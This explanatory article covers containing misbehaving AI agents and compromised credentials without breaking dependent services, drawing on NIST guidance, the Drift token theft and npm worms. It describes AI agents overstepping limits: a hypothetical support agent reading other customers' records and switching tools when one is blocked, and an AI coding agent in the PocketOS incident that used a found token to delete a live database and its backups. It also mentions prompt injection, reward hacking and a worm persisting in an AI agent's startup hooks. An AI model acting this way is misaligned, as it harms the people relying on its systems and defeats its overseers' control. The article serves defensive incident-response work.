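# Containing an AI workload or credential without breaking the services that depend on it

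## What containment means for an AI workload, and what it can break

Containment means limiting further harm from an incident before anyone has removed the cause. Security teams have long done this with ordinary computers by taking an infected laptop off the network or locking an account that an intruder has taken over. They now have to contain AI systems too, and because other people and programs often rely on the work these systems do, containing one can also stop that work.

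An AI workload is a running AI system together with what it runs on. The term covers agents, endpoints that serve a model to other software, training runs and evaluations. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance from six government agencies, defines an agent as a system that uses a large language model to interpret information, make decisions and take actions on its own. A credential is a secret or token that lets software act on another system, such as an API key. A consumer is any person, service or scheduled job that stops working properly if someone cuts off the workload or credential.

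In a hypothetical example, a company runs a support agent that answers customers' tickets and issues refunds. The agent uses one credential to access the company's internal records. Three other jobs use the same credential: a nightly billing export, a month-end report, and a fraud check that runs about three times a month. The agent has begun reading records that aren't mentioned in any ticket, and nobody knows why yet.

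The export, the report and the fraud check use the credential but do not depend on the agent, so switching the agent off does not affect them. Revoking the credential breaks all three, though at different times. The export fails that night, while the month-end report may not fail for weeks. Any cut therefore requires estimates of the residual risk (the harm still possible afterwards) and the service impact (the loss to legitimate consumers).

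### Containment, removing the cause, and recovery

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current incident guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes containment as preventing an incident from expanding. During eradication, which comes next, responders deal with the cause by deleting malware, closing the entry points and fixing the vulnerabilities that the attacker used. In recovery, they restore normal operation and confirm that the systems work. For the support agent, containment might mean removing its access to customer records. Eradication would mean finding and fixing whatever made it read them, and recovery would mean restoring the access and checking that refunds still go out.

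Guidance places credential actions in more than one phase of this scheme. Nelson and colleagues put disabling breached accounts under eradication and changing passwords under recovery. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, adapted the NIST scheme to AI in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). One table in the framework puts revoking leaked keys under containment, while the summary puts rotating keys under eradication and recovery. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises responders to revoke or rotate an agent's tokens as immediate containment, then reset credentials again during recovery.

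The disagreement is mostly about labels, since the same action serves different purposes at different times, but the label can still mislead. Rotation replaces a credential and invalidates the old one, which locks out anyone holding a stolen copy. In the company's case, theft was never shown to be the problem, so if the same agent receives the new credential, it can make every stray read again.

### Seven places to cut

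The *Containment* page of AWS's incident guide lists three basic steps: block traffic from a source, remove access, or block traffic to a target. An AI workload gives a team more places to intervene, because it can cut off the model, its tools or its memory separately.

| Where the cut falls | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint (the address to which software sends prompts) | New model output, for every application that uses the endpoint | Tool calls already under way; every credential |
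| Tools (functions the agent can call, such as issuing a refund) | One kind of action by the agent | The agent's other tools; the credential behind the disabled tool |
| Credential | Every new action that needs it, by every consumer | The agent's process, with any other credentials it holds; copies of data it has already read |
| Network | Traffic between the workload and the blocked addresses | Work inside the machine; use of the same credential from other machines |
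| Memory or document store | Retrieval of the suspect material | Tools and credentials; text that a live session has already loaded |
| Job queue | Delivery of new work | Jobs already started; requests that bypass the queue |
| Machines beneath | Every process on them, related or not | The credential; copies of the workload on other machines |

Responders can easily make the mistake of killing the agent's process but leaving its token valid. The records system checks the token that arrives with a request whether or not the agent is running, so a second copy of the agent, or a thief with a copy of the token, can keep using the system. The main point of NHI Management Group's *How do security teams respond when an AI agent needs to be contained quickly?* is that pausing execution leaves the danger in place as long as the agent's permissions remain active. The group sells training on software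 accounts, so it has an interest in the subject, but the point follows from how tokens work.

Cutting off an agent's access to specific tools is often the most precise way to contain it. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), written by Deloitte consultants for the Cloud Security Alliance, argues that teams should be able to revoke an agent's access to a single connector, the link between the agent and one outside system, within minutes and without redeploying the application. Without that ability, it argues, the team is left with a service outage. But the team has to restrict the right tool. For agents that misuse their tools, the Isle of Man centre suggests a switch to read-only tools and human approval for high-impact actions. That would suit an agent that was issuing bad refunds, but here the harm is the reading itself, which a read-only agent could continue.

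Containment at a lower layer, such as the machine instead of one workload on it, tends to affect other workloads too. AWS's *Incident response and forensics* covers Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across many machines and groups the containers into pods. A rule that denies all traffic to a pod severs its connections and may stop an attack in progress, but it may do nothing if the attacker has already reached the underlying machine. The team then has to isolate the machine, which AWS warns affects every container on it. Revoking the pod's temporary credentials is a separate step. Google Cloud's *Mitigate security incidents* says that limiting network access reduces risk, but that an attacker with a critical vulnerability to exploit can still move to other systems.

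A milder option at the same level is to cordon the machine. This keeps the Kubernetes scheduler from placing new pods there, as AWS explains in a post on its security blog, but cordoning alone does not remove the pods already running. Pausing a job queue has the same limit. New tickets wait, but the agent still finishes the ticket it is working on.

Containment can itself do damage. The 2012 edition of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* describes a malicious process that regularly pings another machine. When responders disconnect the infected host, the pings fail and the process overwrites or encrypts the disk. With AI workloads, responders are probably more likely to destroy their own evidence. For a model with memory, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. For a system that fetches documents before it answers, it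 recommends quarantining the source of the documents. It also advises making forensic copies first. A model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so the stored prompts, documents and outputs may be the only record of what steered the agent.

### Why the choice is harder with AI

An agent works with delegated access, and it may pass that access on. Meghnagi and colleagues describe chains of agents that invoke one another, often with inherited permissions and little that a defender can observe. They want investigators to ask what the attacker could have reached from the compromised session, as well as what the attacker did. For the support agent, the attacker could have reached everything that the shared credential opens, which may be far more than the records that appear in the log.

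Containment is more disruptive when services share a credential. A team can revoke the credential with one command, but it can't revoke it for only one service unless the system that checks the credential can tell the callers apart. NHI Management Group concedes that tighter containment can break business-critical automations and that there is no universal standard for balancing containment against continuity, especially where the agent is part of a customer-facing workflow or a shared platform.

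An AI workload can also do harm quickly. Microsoft argues in a security blog post that a gap in a safety classifier produces thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. It gives no count from a real incident, so the number is best read as an illustration. An agent that opens one record a second would open 3,600 in the hour its owners spend finding out who runs the month-end report.

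The team may also have to act before it knows the cause. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of AI incident (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). The first covers attacks on the AI system, and the second covers harm from the system's use or malfunction, such as reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to score well on its objective. The joint government guidance also allows for the second category. As quoted by TinyFish, an AI company, it advises organizations to assume that agentic systems "may behave unexpectedly" and to plan deployments accordingly.

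How to stop the stray reads depends on their cause. If someone hid an instruction in a ticket and the model followed it (prompt injection), keeping that ticket away from the agent and clearing any session that has already read it would end them. If a recent update to the search tool makes it return neighbouring records by mistake, restoring the old version would stop them, and removing the ticket would not help. If there is no attacker or bug, and the model looks up other customers' refunds because that helps it settle tickets, neither step would help.

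Switching the agent off stops the reads in all three cases but leaves tickets unanswered. It does not stop them in a fourth case, where someone has copied the credential and a log that identifies callers by credential shows the thief's reads as the agent's. Only revoking the credential stops the reads in all four cases, but it also breaks the export, the report and the fraud check. The action that requires the least knowledge of the cause therefore disrupts these three jobs the most.

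More investigation does not always resolve the doubt. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow the contributing factors without isolating one defect. Meghnagi and colleagues write that the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, so failing to reproduce the fault is weak evidence that it is gone.

### The NIST criteria, and what revision 3 changed

The 2012 NIST guide, revision 2 of Special Publication 800-61, has the best-known list of criteria for choosing a containment strategy. It names six:

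1. Potential damage to resources, and theft of them. For the support agent, this is the harm from every record within its reach.
2. The need to preserve evidence, here the agent's prompts, memory and tool calls.
3. Service availability, including services to outside parties. Customers wait for refunds, and the three other jobs need the credential.
4. The time and resources that the strategy takes. Revoking a credential takes minutes, and issuing separate ones to four consumers takes much longer.
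5. Effectiveness, with partial and full containment as the examples.
6. Duration. NIST contrasts an emergency workaround that staff remove after four hours, a temporary one that they remove after two weeks, and a permanent solution.

NIST attaches no weights to the six criteria and gives no rule for when they conflict, as damage and service availability do in the example. Duration greatly affects which services are lost. If the company disables the shared credential for four hours in the afternoon, only the support agent loses service, provided that no fraud check or month-end report falls due. If it disables the credential for two weeks, it also loses fourteen nightly exports, one or two fraud checks and quite possibly a month-end report.

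Revision 3, by Nelson and colleagues, replaced the whole guide in April 2025. They argue that the details of incident response change too often, and vary too much between technologies, to fit in one static publication. They therefore drop most of the how-to and tie their recommendations to the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. They also write that response and recovery usually took a day or two in 2012, but that recovery now often takes weeks or months. Duration therefore matters more than it did, because a long cut affects consumers that a short one misses.

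Revision 3 no longer presents the six criteria as a single list. Nelson and colleagues suggest that criteria for containment could include the type of incident, the duration of the measure and some of a set of risk factors, such as the criticality of the asset, the functional impact of the incident, its impact on data, the stage of the activity, the character of the threat actor, and recoverability. Evidence has its own entry elsewhere in the document. Service availability is no longer named among the factors for containment. The closest factor is functional impact, which covers damage done by the incident, whereas the 2012 item also covered damage done by the containment measure. Revision 3 does tell responders to consider the disruption their own work may cause, but in deciding the timing of recovery.

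This is a real loss for a shared credential, though AWS still reproduces all six of the older criteria in its guide. Revision 3 does recommend considering automatic containment, such as halting an infected container, while leaving human responders free to choose their own actions. That is relevant to fast-moving agents, but the revision was not written with AI in mind. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, notes that it does not presume defenders use AI, and he was still asking in May 2026 which incidents would justify new guidance. At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon announced one strand of work on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction.

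Revision 3 calls for responders to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. It notes that the two can conflict and leaves the choice to the organisation.

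## The case for cutting at once and the case for watching first

Incident responders disagree about how long to observe an attacker before acting. Some cut at once, removing the suspect system or credential as soon as they are confident it is doing harm. Others watch first, leaving it running while they trace every route the intruder could use, and then close all the routes together. Both approaches grew out of work against human intruders, but a malfunctioning support agent may not have an intruder behind it.

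### Cutting at once

Harm usually grows for as long as access lasts. Responders rarely know the full scope of an incident, so a team that waits to learn it before cutting access may wait indefinitely. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) urges security teams to contain threats "at machine speed, faster than the adversary can move". In *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) says defenders should treat routine malware alerts as a sign that a second, worse intrusion is coming, and clean up before a human attacker gets to work.

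The vendors' own measurements are the main evidence for this urgency. Palo Alto Networks analyzed more than 750 incidents from October 2024 to September 2025. In the fastest quarter of them, attackers took 72 minutes to get from first access to stealing data, down from 285 the year before, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an attacker's first access and their move to another system. For criminal groups in 2025, it averaged 29 minutes, and the shortest was 27 seconds.

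Some criminals specialise in breaking in and handing their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Mandiant's Kutscher reports that the median time to that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Elsewhere, Mandiant writes only that the hand-off "sometimes" takes less than 30 seconds, so the median probably covers only intrusions in which one group passed access to another.

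All three companies sell incident response, and their samples are mostly their own cases. None of these figures measures how fast a misbehaving AI agent does harm. The measured times also start when the attacker gets in, which may be long before anyone notices. If an alert arrives an hour after entry, a team has twelve minutes left to stop a theft that takes 72 minutes.

An immediate cut can be narrow. In *IR in focus*, written for the security company Red Canary, Johansen separates isolation from containment. Isolation takes one infected machine off the network, and he would automate it for severe alerts. Containment covers wider measures, such as disabling accounts or closing parts of the network. He leaves these to people because they can disrupt operations, but he wants those people to have the authority to act without first asking several levels of management. In the support agent's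 case, software could pause the agent, while a person would decide whether to revoke the credential it shares with three other jobs.

Attackers hit two British retailers, Marks and Spencer and the Co-op, within days of each other in April 2025, which seems to offer a natural experiment. Marks and Spencer suffered a ransomware attack, stopped taking online orders for about six weeks, and told investors to expect the attack to reduce operating profit by around £300 million. The Co-op shut down parts of its own network early. People claiming to be the attackers told the BBC in May 2025 that this had locked them out before they could deploy ransomware.

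The Co-op still had empty shelves after disconnecting, and the attackers had already copied the personal data of about 6.5 million members. In September 2025 it estimated that the attack had reduced its half-year revenue by £206 million and its profit by £80 million. The evidence that disconnecting saved it from encryption comes largely from the attackers. It is also unclear how much the response explains the difference between its losses and those of Marks and Spencer, which also took some systems offline and, unlike the Co-op, had a large online clothing business that could lose sales.

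### The Drift tokens

The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 is much better documented. Drift is a chat agent for company websites, owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one application act inside another without a password. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker began accessing the company's code repositories in March 2025, later reached Drift's cloud account, and took customers' tokens from it.

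*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from Salesforce customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft announced the revocation on the day it detected the problem, so it cut access at once, but by then the attacker had finished stealing data from at least one victim.

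That victim was Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website and has published the attacker's movements to the second. The attacker logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and spent parts of the next few days working out what the account held. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Earlier detection would have helped Cloudflare far more than a faster cut, because a cut triggered by the first login would have had four and a half days to take effect, while one triggered by the export would have had three minutes. The revocation came three days after the export, and Cloudflare did not learn it was a victim until three days after that.

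The 20 August cut was also too narrow. Salesloft told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected, and asked the rest to log in and reconnect. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to get into a very small number of Google Workspace mail accounts. Several companies made further cuts.

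| Date (2025) | Who cut | What they cut | Who lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Drift customers using Salesforce, until an administrator reconnected |
| 23–29 August | Cloudflare | Drift, then every third-party connection to its own Salesforce account | Cloudflare itself, until it set up each connection again with new secrets |
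| 28 August | Google | Drift Email tokens and Drift's link to Google Workspace | Customers using Drift with Workspace |
| 28 August | Salesforce | Drift's links to Salesforce, Slack and Pardot, then all Salesloft products | Everyone using Salesloft with Salesforce, until at least 7 September |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Drift itself | Every Drift customer, with the core chat back from 16 September |

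Salesforce's second cut on 28 August went furthest beyond the evidence, because it disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform, where Salesloft had found no malicious activity. Martin (2025) reported in *Salesforce Disables All Integrations With Salesloft* that Salesforce told customers no Salesloft app could connect "until further notice". Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), a dated log of the outage, shows that the company was investigating sync errors nearly three hours before it told customers the cause.

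Sales staff could still phone and email people through Salesloft, but their activity no longer reached Salesforce, changes to records stopped syncing in either direction, and the forecasting pages became inaccessible or out of date. Salesloft's AI agents kept running on data from before the cut, so its deal-summary agent used an increasingly outdated copy of the customer's records. The cut also affected customers of a third company, Orum, whose *Salesforce and Salesloft* (2025) warned them that they might see errors caused by the disabled connection.

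Salesforce restored the connection after ten days but kept Drift disabled, according to Martin in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*. Customers then had to reconcile two sets of records that no longer matched before syncing could resume. Mandiant eventually found only limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's main application, so cutting off more than Drift probably prevented little theft. Nobody could have known that on 28 August, when the scope of the breach had just turned out to be larger than Salesloft had believed.

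I think the case supports cutting known access at once, with a warning about what comes next.

If Salesloft had waited to learn the full scope, the attacker could have used the Salesforce tokens for at least eight more days. But asking customers to reconnect was safe only if Drift itself was secure. Mandiant's summary, which Salesloft published, dates the intrusion up to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. Salesloft has not reported any theft with reissued tokens, but customers who were quick to reconnect gave new ones to a system that the attacker may still have been inside.

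Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other products with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the other provider.

### Watching first

Suppose an intruder holds a stolen token and has also created a spare account that nobody has noticed. If responders revoke the token, the intruder learns that they have been found, switches to the spare account, and drops the tools and addresses that gave them away. The intruder still has access, but the responders can no longer watch them, because the token was the only route they could monitor.

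In a post about the work of the recovery firm MOXFIVE, CrowdStrike warns that "piecemeal containment actions" lead to a lengthy game of "whack-a-mole". It advises responders to find all the ways the attacker keeps their access, then cut them all at the same time. This advice applies only when the attacker is likely to want a long-term presence and responders do not yet understand how far the access extends. For many of today's attacks, especially visibly destructive ones, CrowdStrike recommends starting containment immediately.

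Government guidance makes a similar case. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from the US cyber defence agency CISA and partners in four other countries, lists resetting credentials too early among responders' common mistakes, because the attacker probably has several credentials and may be able to create more. In 2021 CISA published eviction guidance for networks caught up in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, with separate phases for preparing the eviction, carrying it out and checking it. CISA expected the eviction to require disconnecting the organisation's network from the internet for three to five days.

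Watching first postpones the outage for services that depend on a system and may make it larger, but it gives time to prepare. CrowdStrike accepts the same tradeoff when it recommends planning before resetting every password, including those of service accounts, to avoid making the disruption worse.

Long intrusions strengthen this argument. Kutscher reports that the median time between an attacker's entry and discovery in 2025 was 14 days, but 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. An attacker who has been inside for four months has had time to set up other ways in, and one more day may add little to the loss. But it may also be too late to find those other ways in. Kutscher notes that intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90.

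Watching first lets the harm continue, and a quiet intruder can make that risk look smaller than it is. Cloudflare's attacker did nothing visible for nearly 48 hours between 14 and 16 August. A team watching would have seen reconnaissance, then silence, then the attacker counting the support cases, and the next day the loss of the text of every case in three minutes. Watching is tolerable only if someone has already blocked the worst action or can stop it before it finishes.

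### When the cut itself does damage

Some malware does damage when responders cut it off. In 2012, NIST gave the example of a process that destroyed the data on a disk once its pings failed. Several security companies reported similar behavior in a worm that spread in November 2025 through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The worm stole credentials from developers' machines, published them on the code-hosting site GitHub, and used stolen npm tokens to infect more packages.

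GitLab (2025) found a worm with a "dead man's switch" that would delete the user's files if an infected machine lost access to both GitHub and npm. GitLab warned that if npm revoked stolen tokens in bulk, the worm could delete files on thousands of machines at once.

The worm tried to delete files under narrower conditions than that warning suggests. Koi lists four conditions that all had to hold: the worm could not log in to GitHub, create a repository there, fetch another GitHub token, or find an npm token. Datadog Security Labs likewise reports that it tried to delete files only if it could neither spread nor send data out. Revoking a single token would often not have triggered the deletion, because the worm searched GitHub for tokens stolen from other victims and used those instead. A machine with no usable credentials could have met the conditions even if no responder had intervened.

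GitLab describes the worm as monitoring its access continuously, but the code GitLab published shows the check without a loop to repeat it, so it is less certain that revoking tokens after the worm had run would have triggered the deletion. The destructive function was real, but the mass wipe was a prediction from the code, and Techzine, citing researchers, reports that the function did not appear to have been widely activated.

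With a related worm in 2026, revoking the stolen token triggered the damage. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes a background program that checked every 60 seconds whether the token still worked, and deleted the developer's home directory if it did not. Infinum reports that its own team avoided the wipe. Akamai describes the same mechanism and adds that the worm installed itself in the startup hooks of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, where it survived the removal of the infected package.

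For this worm, SANS Internet Storm Center recommends disconnecting the machine from the network without shutting it down, copying the evidence, removing the watcher, and then replacing the credentials. Going by that advice, disconnecting is safe here, but in NIST's example it was the trigger, so no single order works for all malware. Delay also carries a risk, because the stolen token stays valid while the team cleans the machine. Still, removing a known watcher should take far less time than finding every route an intruder might have, so the trap is a weak argument for watching for long.

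### The facts on which the two sides differ

The two sides disagree partly because they picture different attackers. The speed figures describe criminals who want to steal or encrypt data quickly, while the advice against cutting access piecemeal concerns intruders who want to stay. In the first hour, a team often doesn't know which kind it is dealing with, and with an AI workload it may be neither.

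Advocates of watching first assume that somebody will notice the cut and react. In the support agent's case, that assumption fits a thief with a copy of the credential, but not a faulty search tool, which can't notice or react. It partly fits a hidden instruction in a ticket, because the author may notice that it has stopped working and send another. A model that reads other customers' records because they help it settle tickets can react to a cut without knowing about the responders. If they block one tool, it may try another that returns the same records.

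The case for watching first assumes that the intruder has a route nobody has found. If the shared credential is the only way into the records system, revoking it shuts the intruder out completely, and waiting to coordinate that with other cuts gains nothing. But if the intruder has used the credential to create a second account, revoking it achieves much less.

The two sides also disagree about how much harm another hour of access will do. Suppose the agent opens 20 records an hour that it shouldn't. Watching for a day would expose 480 more, which the company might accept to learn the cause. But if the credential also permits a bulk export, the past rate is a poor guide to the next hour, and the company can't take back records that someone has copied.

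Watching first is worth the delay only if it can reveal something. If the records system logs callers by credential alone, even a week of logs may not distinguish a thief's reads from the agent's. Switching the agent off for an hour might distinguish them, because any reads that continue must come from somewhere else.

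## The case for the smallest reversible step

Responders can often limit an AI workload without stopping it. Under the smallest-step rule, they choose the action that disrupts service least while bringing the expected harm below a level the organisation has agreed on. If two actions do this equally well, they prefer the one they can undo. They also decide in advance what will trigger a harsher step, such as an AI support agent making one more read outside its permitted scope.

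Government advice includes parts of this rule. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells responders that containment should be reversible and stop ongoing harm first. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that fixed responses to AI incidents may cause excessive downtime, and argues for local control of the part that misbehaves. It adds that being able to control a system but not observe it leads to excessive countermeasures. For instance, if the company's logs did not show which records the support agent opened, the company could hardly block only the stray reads.

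Engineers who run large websites treat ordinary outages in much the same way. In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) argues that a team should limit the damage before it understands the fault, using a few prepared actions such as returning to an earlier version or blocking one abusive user. She warns that the team still has to recognise the kind of failure, and that a mitigation nobody has practised won't work. Her advice is about outages, though, and an AI workload, unlike a software fault, may try to get around the fix.

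### The steps in order

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves open | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Actions beyond a set number per hour | The same harm at a slower pace; a single very damaging action | Raise the limit |
| Human approval | Actions that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Actions that need no approval; careless approvals | Drop the requirement and clear the backlog |
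| Removal of write tools | Refunds, deletions and changes to records | All reading, including bulk copying | Reconnect the tools |
| Restriction by destination or data | Access to the blocked addresses or records | Misuse of whatever remains allowed | Restore the old access list |
| Pause | New actions by this agent | The credential; other copies of the agent | Resume, after checking half-finished work |
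| Network quarantine | Traffic between the workload and everything else | Use of the credential from other machines | Restore the old network rules |
| Disabling | All work by the agent, or new logins with the credential | Sessions already open; other credentials; data already copied | Re-enable |
| Deletion | The same as disabling | The same as disabling | Rebuild from a backup, if there is one |

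The steps run roughly from the least service impact to the most, but the order can vary by service. Requiring human approval has little effect on service if the agent issues ten refunds a day. If it issues ten a minute, the approval queue would amount to an outage, and briefly pausing the agent might do less damage.

A rate limit works best against bursts. Suppose the support agent opens 200 records an hour, including 20 outside its task. Halving its rate would halve both those stray reads and its useful work. A limit of 1,000 an hour would not affect normal work, but a bulk copy of 100,000 records would take about four days instead of minutes.

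Responders can apply most of these steps to a credential as well as to an agent, but then the steps affect every service that uses the credential. If the nightly billing export reads 50,000 records through the shared credential, the limit of 1,000 an hour would keep it from finishing overnight. Making the credential read-only would leave the export working but might break the fraud check, if that job writes its findings back to the records. For a suspected theft, restricting the credential by source address is often the least disruptive option. The records system would accept the credential only from the machines that run the four known jobs. This blocks a thief on any other machine and disrupts almost nothing if the company has a complete list of the machines those jobs use.

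Pausing a credential is the same as disabling it, and the change doesn't always take effect immediately. Some systems verify a token's signature and expiry date without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, so they accept a disabled token until it expires.

The steps only work if something outside the model enforces them. The model may ignore a prompt that tells it to leave other customers' records alone. The company could instead route the agent's record requests through a small program that returns only the records of the customer named in the ticket. That would end the stray reads without affecting the other three jobs, whether the cause was a hidden instruction, a faulty search tool or the model's own habit. It would not stop a thief who had a copy of the credential.

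Deletion is rarely appropriate for containment. Disabling a workload or credential stops everything that deleting it would, and deletion can destroy evidence and make it impossible to restore what was removed. AWS's containment runbooks, by contrast, save the existing settings before changing them.

### Counting the cost of a response

The rule is based on research into automatic response systems. Early systems used a fixed table that matched each type of alert to a countermeasure, regardless of what it might break. In 2002, Toth and Kruegel of the Technical University of Vienna objected that such tables were inflexible and proposed calculating the damage each response would cause before choosing one.

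Their method starts from a model of the network that records which services and users depend on which resources. For each possible response, such as a new firewall rule, the system works out which resources would become unreachable. It then follows the dependencies to find the services that would suffer because something they need is gone, and adds up the damage. It chooses the response that meets the security requirement with the least damage to legitimate users. If the company applied this to its shared credential, the calculation would include the export, the fraud check and the month-end report only if somebody had entered them in the model. It would miss the harm to anything left out, which may be serious.

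Toth and Kruegel estimated the harm done by a response. By 2010, researchers who had extended their work with service-dependency models complained that such estimates still favoured availability over confidentiality and integrity. A method with that bias will tend to leave a data thief connected, because the theft doesn't interrupt the service. The harm from responding also has to be compared with the harm from leaving the threat alone, which *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (2025) offers a way to estimate. It maps the sequences of exploits an attacker could use, gives each a probability, and combines the probabilities with the severity of each vulnerability to get an expected impact on each service.

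*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to automatic repair. The software it describes scores each proposed repair on three measures: how many services it would disturb, how likely it is that an operator could not undo it, and how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome. Each measure has its own limit, and the software rejects any repair that exceeds one, however promising it looks. The software can also wait for evidence, call a human or do nothing.

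In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. The standard playbook would have restarted the service, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The new software rejected this because the restart's irreversibility score of 0.59 exceeded the limit of 0.55. It instead drained the connections, an action that scored 0.12, and the fault cleared in 52 seconds.

Across all tests on a train-booking application of 41 services with injected faults, Dai and colleagues' software cut the share of repairs that failed or made things worse from 18.3% with a playbook to 11.2%. Much of that comparison favors the software, because it asked a human for help in 36.5% of cases and the playbook never did. When every method that could ask for help did so about equally often, the gap narrowed to 11.4% for the software against 13.8% for the best rival. The software also missed its target failure rate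 of 10%.

The tests involved faults but no attackers, and the software learned from the historical decisions of a simulated operator. The most serious gap for containment is how it learned which services a repair disturbs. It looked for problems only within 60 seconds of each action, so it would never connect a disabled credential with a month-end report that fails three weeks later.

### The support agent in numbers

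The company can compare its options by calculating the expected hourly loss from each. The costs used here are invented. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, meaning that something is steering the support agent towards harm, rather than the agent making stray reads as a clumsy way of settling tickets. If the threat is real and the company leaves the agent alone, it loses $10,000 an hour, of which $6,000 comes from false refunds and altered records and $4,000 from exposed data. The expected loss from leaving the agent alone is therefore $10,000p an hour.

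Removing write access prevents the 6,000 in harm but leaves the 4,000, and staff must issue refunds by hand, which costs 400 an hour. The expected hourly cost is therefore 4,000p + 400. Disabling the credential ends the harm, assuming no session stays active afterwards, but costs 2,000 an hour in lost service whether or not the threat is real.

| Option | Formula | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
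| Leave the agent alone | 10,000p | **500** | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Remove write access | 4,000p + 400 | 600 | **1,600** | 2,800 |
| Disable the credential | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | **2,000** |

The best choice changes where two formulas are equal. Setting 10,000p equal to 4,000p + 400 gives p = 400/6,000, or about 0.067. Setting 4,000p + 400 equal to 2,000 gives p = 0.4. The company should leave the agent alone if p is below 0.067, remove write access if p is between 0.067 and 0.4, and disable the credential if p is above 0.4.

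If the company could only leave the agent alone or disable the credential, the two options would be equally good at p = 0.2. With a milder step available, it acts on weaker suspicion but needs stronger suspicion before it disables the credential and breaks the other three jobs. It also doesn't need a precise estimate of p, because the milder step is the best choice at both 10% and 35%.

The costs matter more, and they are also guesses. This table changes one estimate at a time.

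| If in fact ... | Remove write access from p = | Disable the credential from p = |
|---|---|---|
| The original estimates are right | 0.067 | 0.40 |
| All the harm is twice as large | 0.033 | 0.20 |
| Removing write access leaves 7,000 of the harm | 0.133 | 0.23 |
| Removing write access leaves 9,000 of the harm | Never | 0.20 |
| Handling refunds by hand costs 1,000 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| Disabling costs 1,200, as no other job is due | 0.067 | 0.20 |
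| Disabling costs 4,000, as a consumer was missed | 0.067 | 0.90 |

Removing write access is never the best choice if it leaves 8,000 or more of the 10,000, as it does when stray reads are the whole problem. In that case, the company needs a different mild step, such as limiting the agent to the records of the customer in the ticket.

Overlooking a consumer of the credential can be the most expensive mistake. At p = 0.5, the company would disable the credential because it expects that to cost 2,000 an hour instead of 2,400. If a forgotten job raises the true cost to 4,000, disabling costs 1,600 an hour more than the alternative. Such surprises are plausible in large systems. In records of production traffic at Alibaba, *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) found that restarting one service typically affected eight, but one case in a hundred affected 59 or more, and the maximum was 177.

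Saul (2025), who runs AWS's customer incident-response team, writes in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that customers improvise, and their containment then does more damage than the attacker. He recommends writing down the containment options for each component of an AI system beforehand, with the business impact of each option and the name of whoever may accept that impact.

Keeping expected harm below an agreed level can require a different step from the one that minimises expected cost. Suppose the company will tolerate an expected harm of 1,000 an hour. Removing write access leaves an expected harm of 4,000p, so it meets that limit only up to p = 0.25. At p = 0.3 the company would disable the credential, even though that costs 400 an hour more than the cheapest option. It might reasonably do so for harm that it can't price well or can't undo, such as the exposure of medical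 records.

### PocketOS and the 48-hour delete

An accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, showed why it matters whether a system lets people undo an action. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* recounts the founder Jer Crane's version of events. Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. It found a token for Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, and used it to delete the live database and its backups with a single command. The deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for an alert to a human to have prevented it.

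The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes in the company's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's API deleted the database immediately, whereas a person who deleted it from the website would have had 48 hours to reverse the decision.

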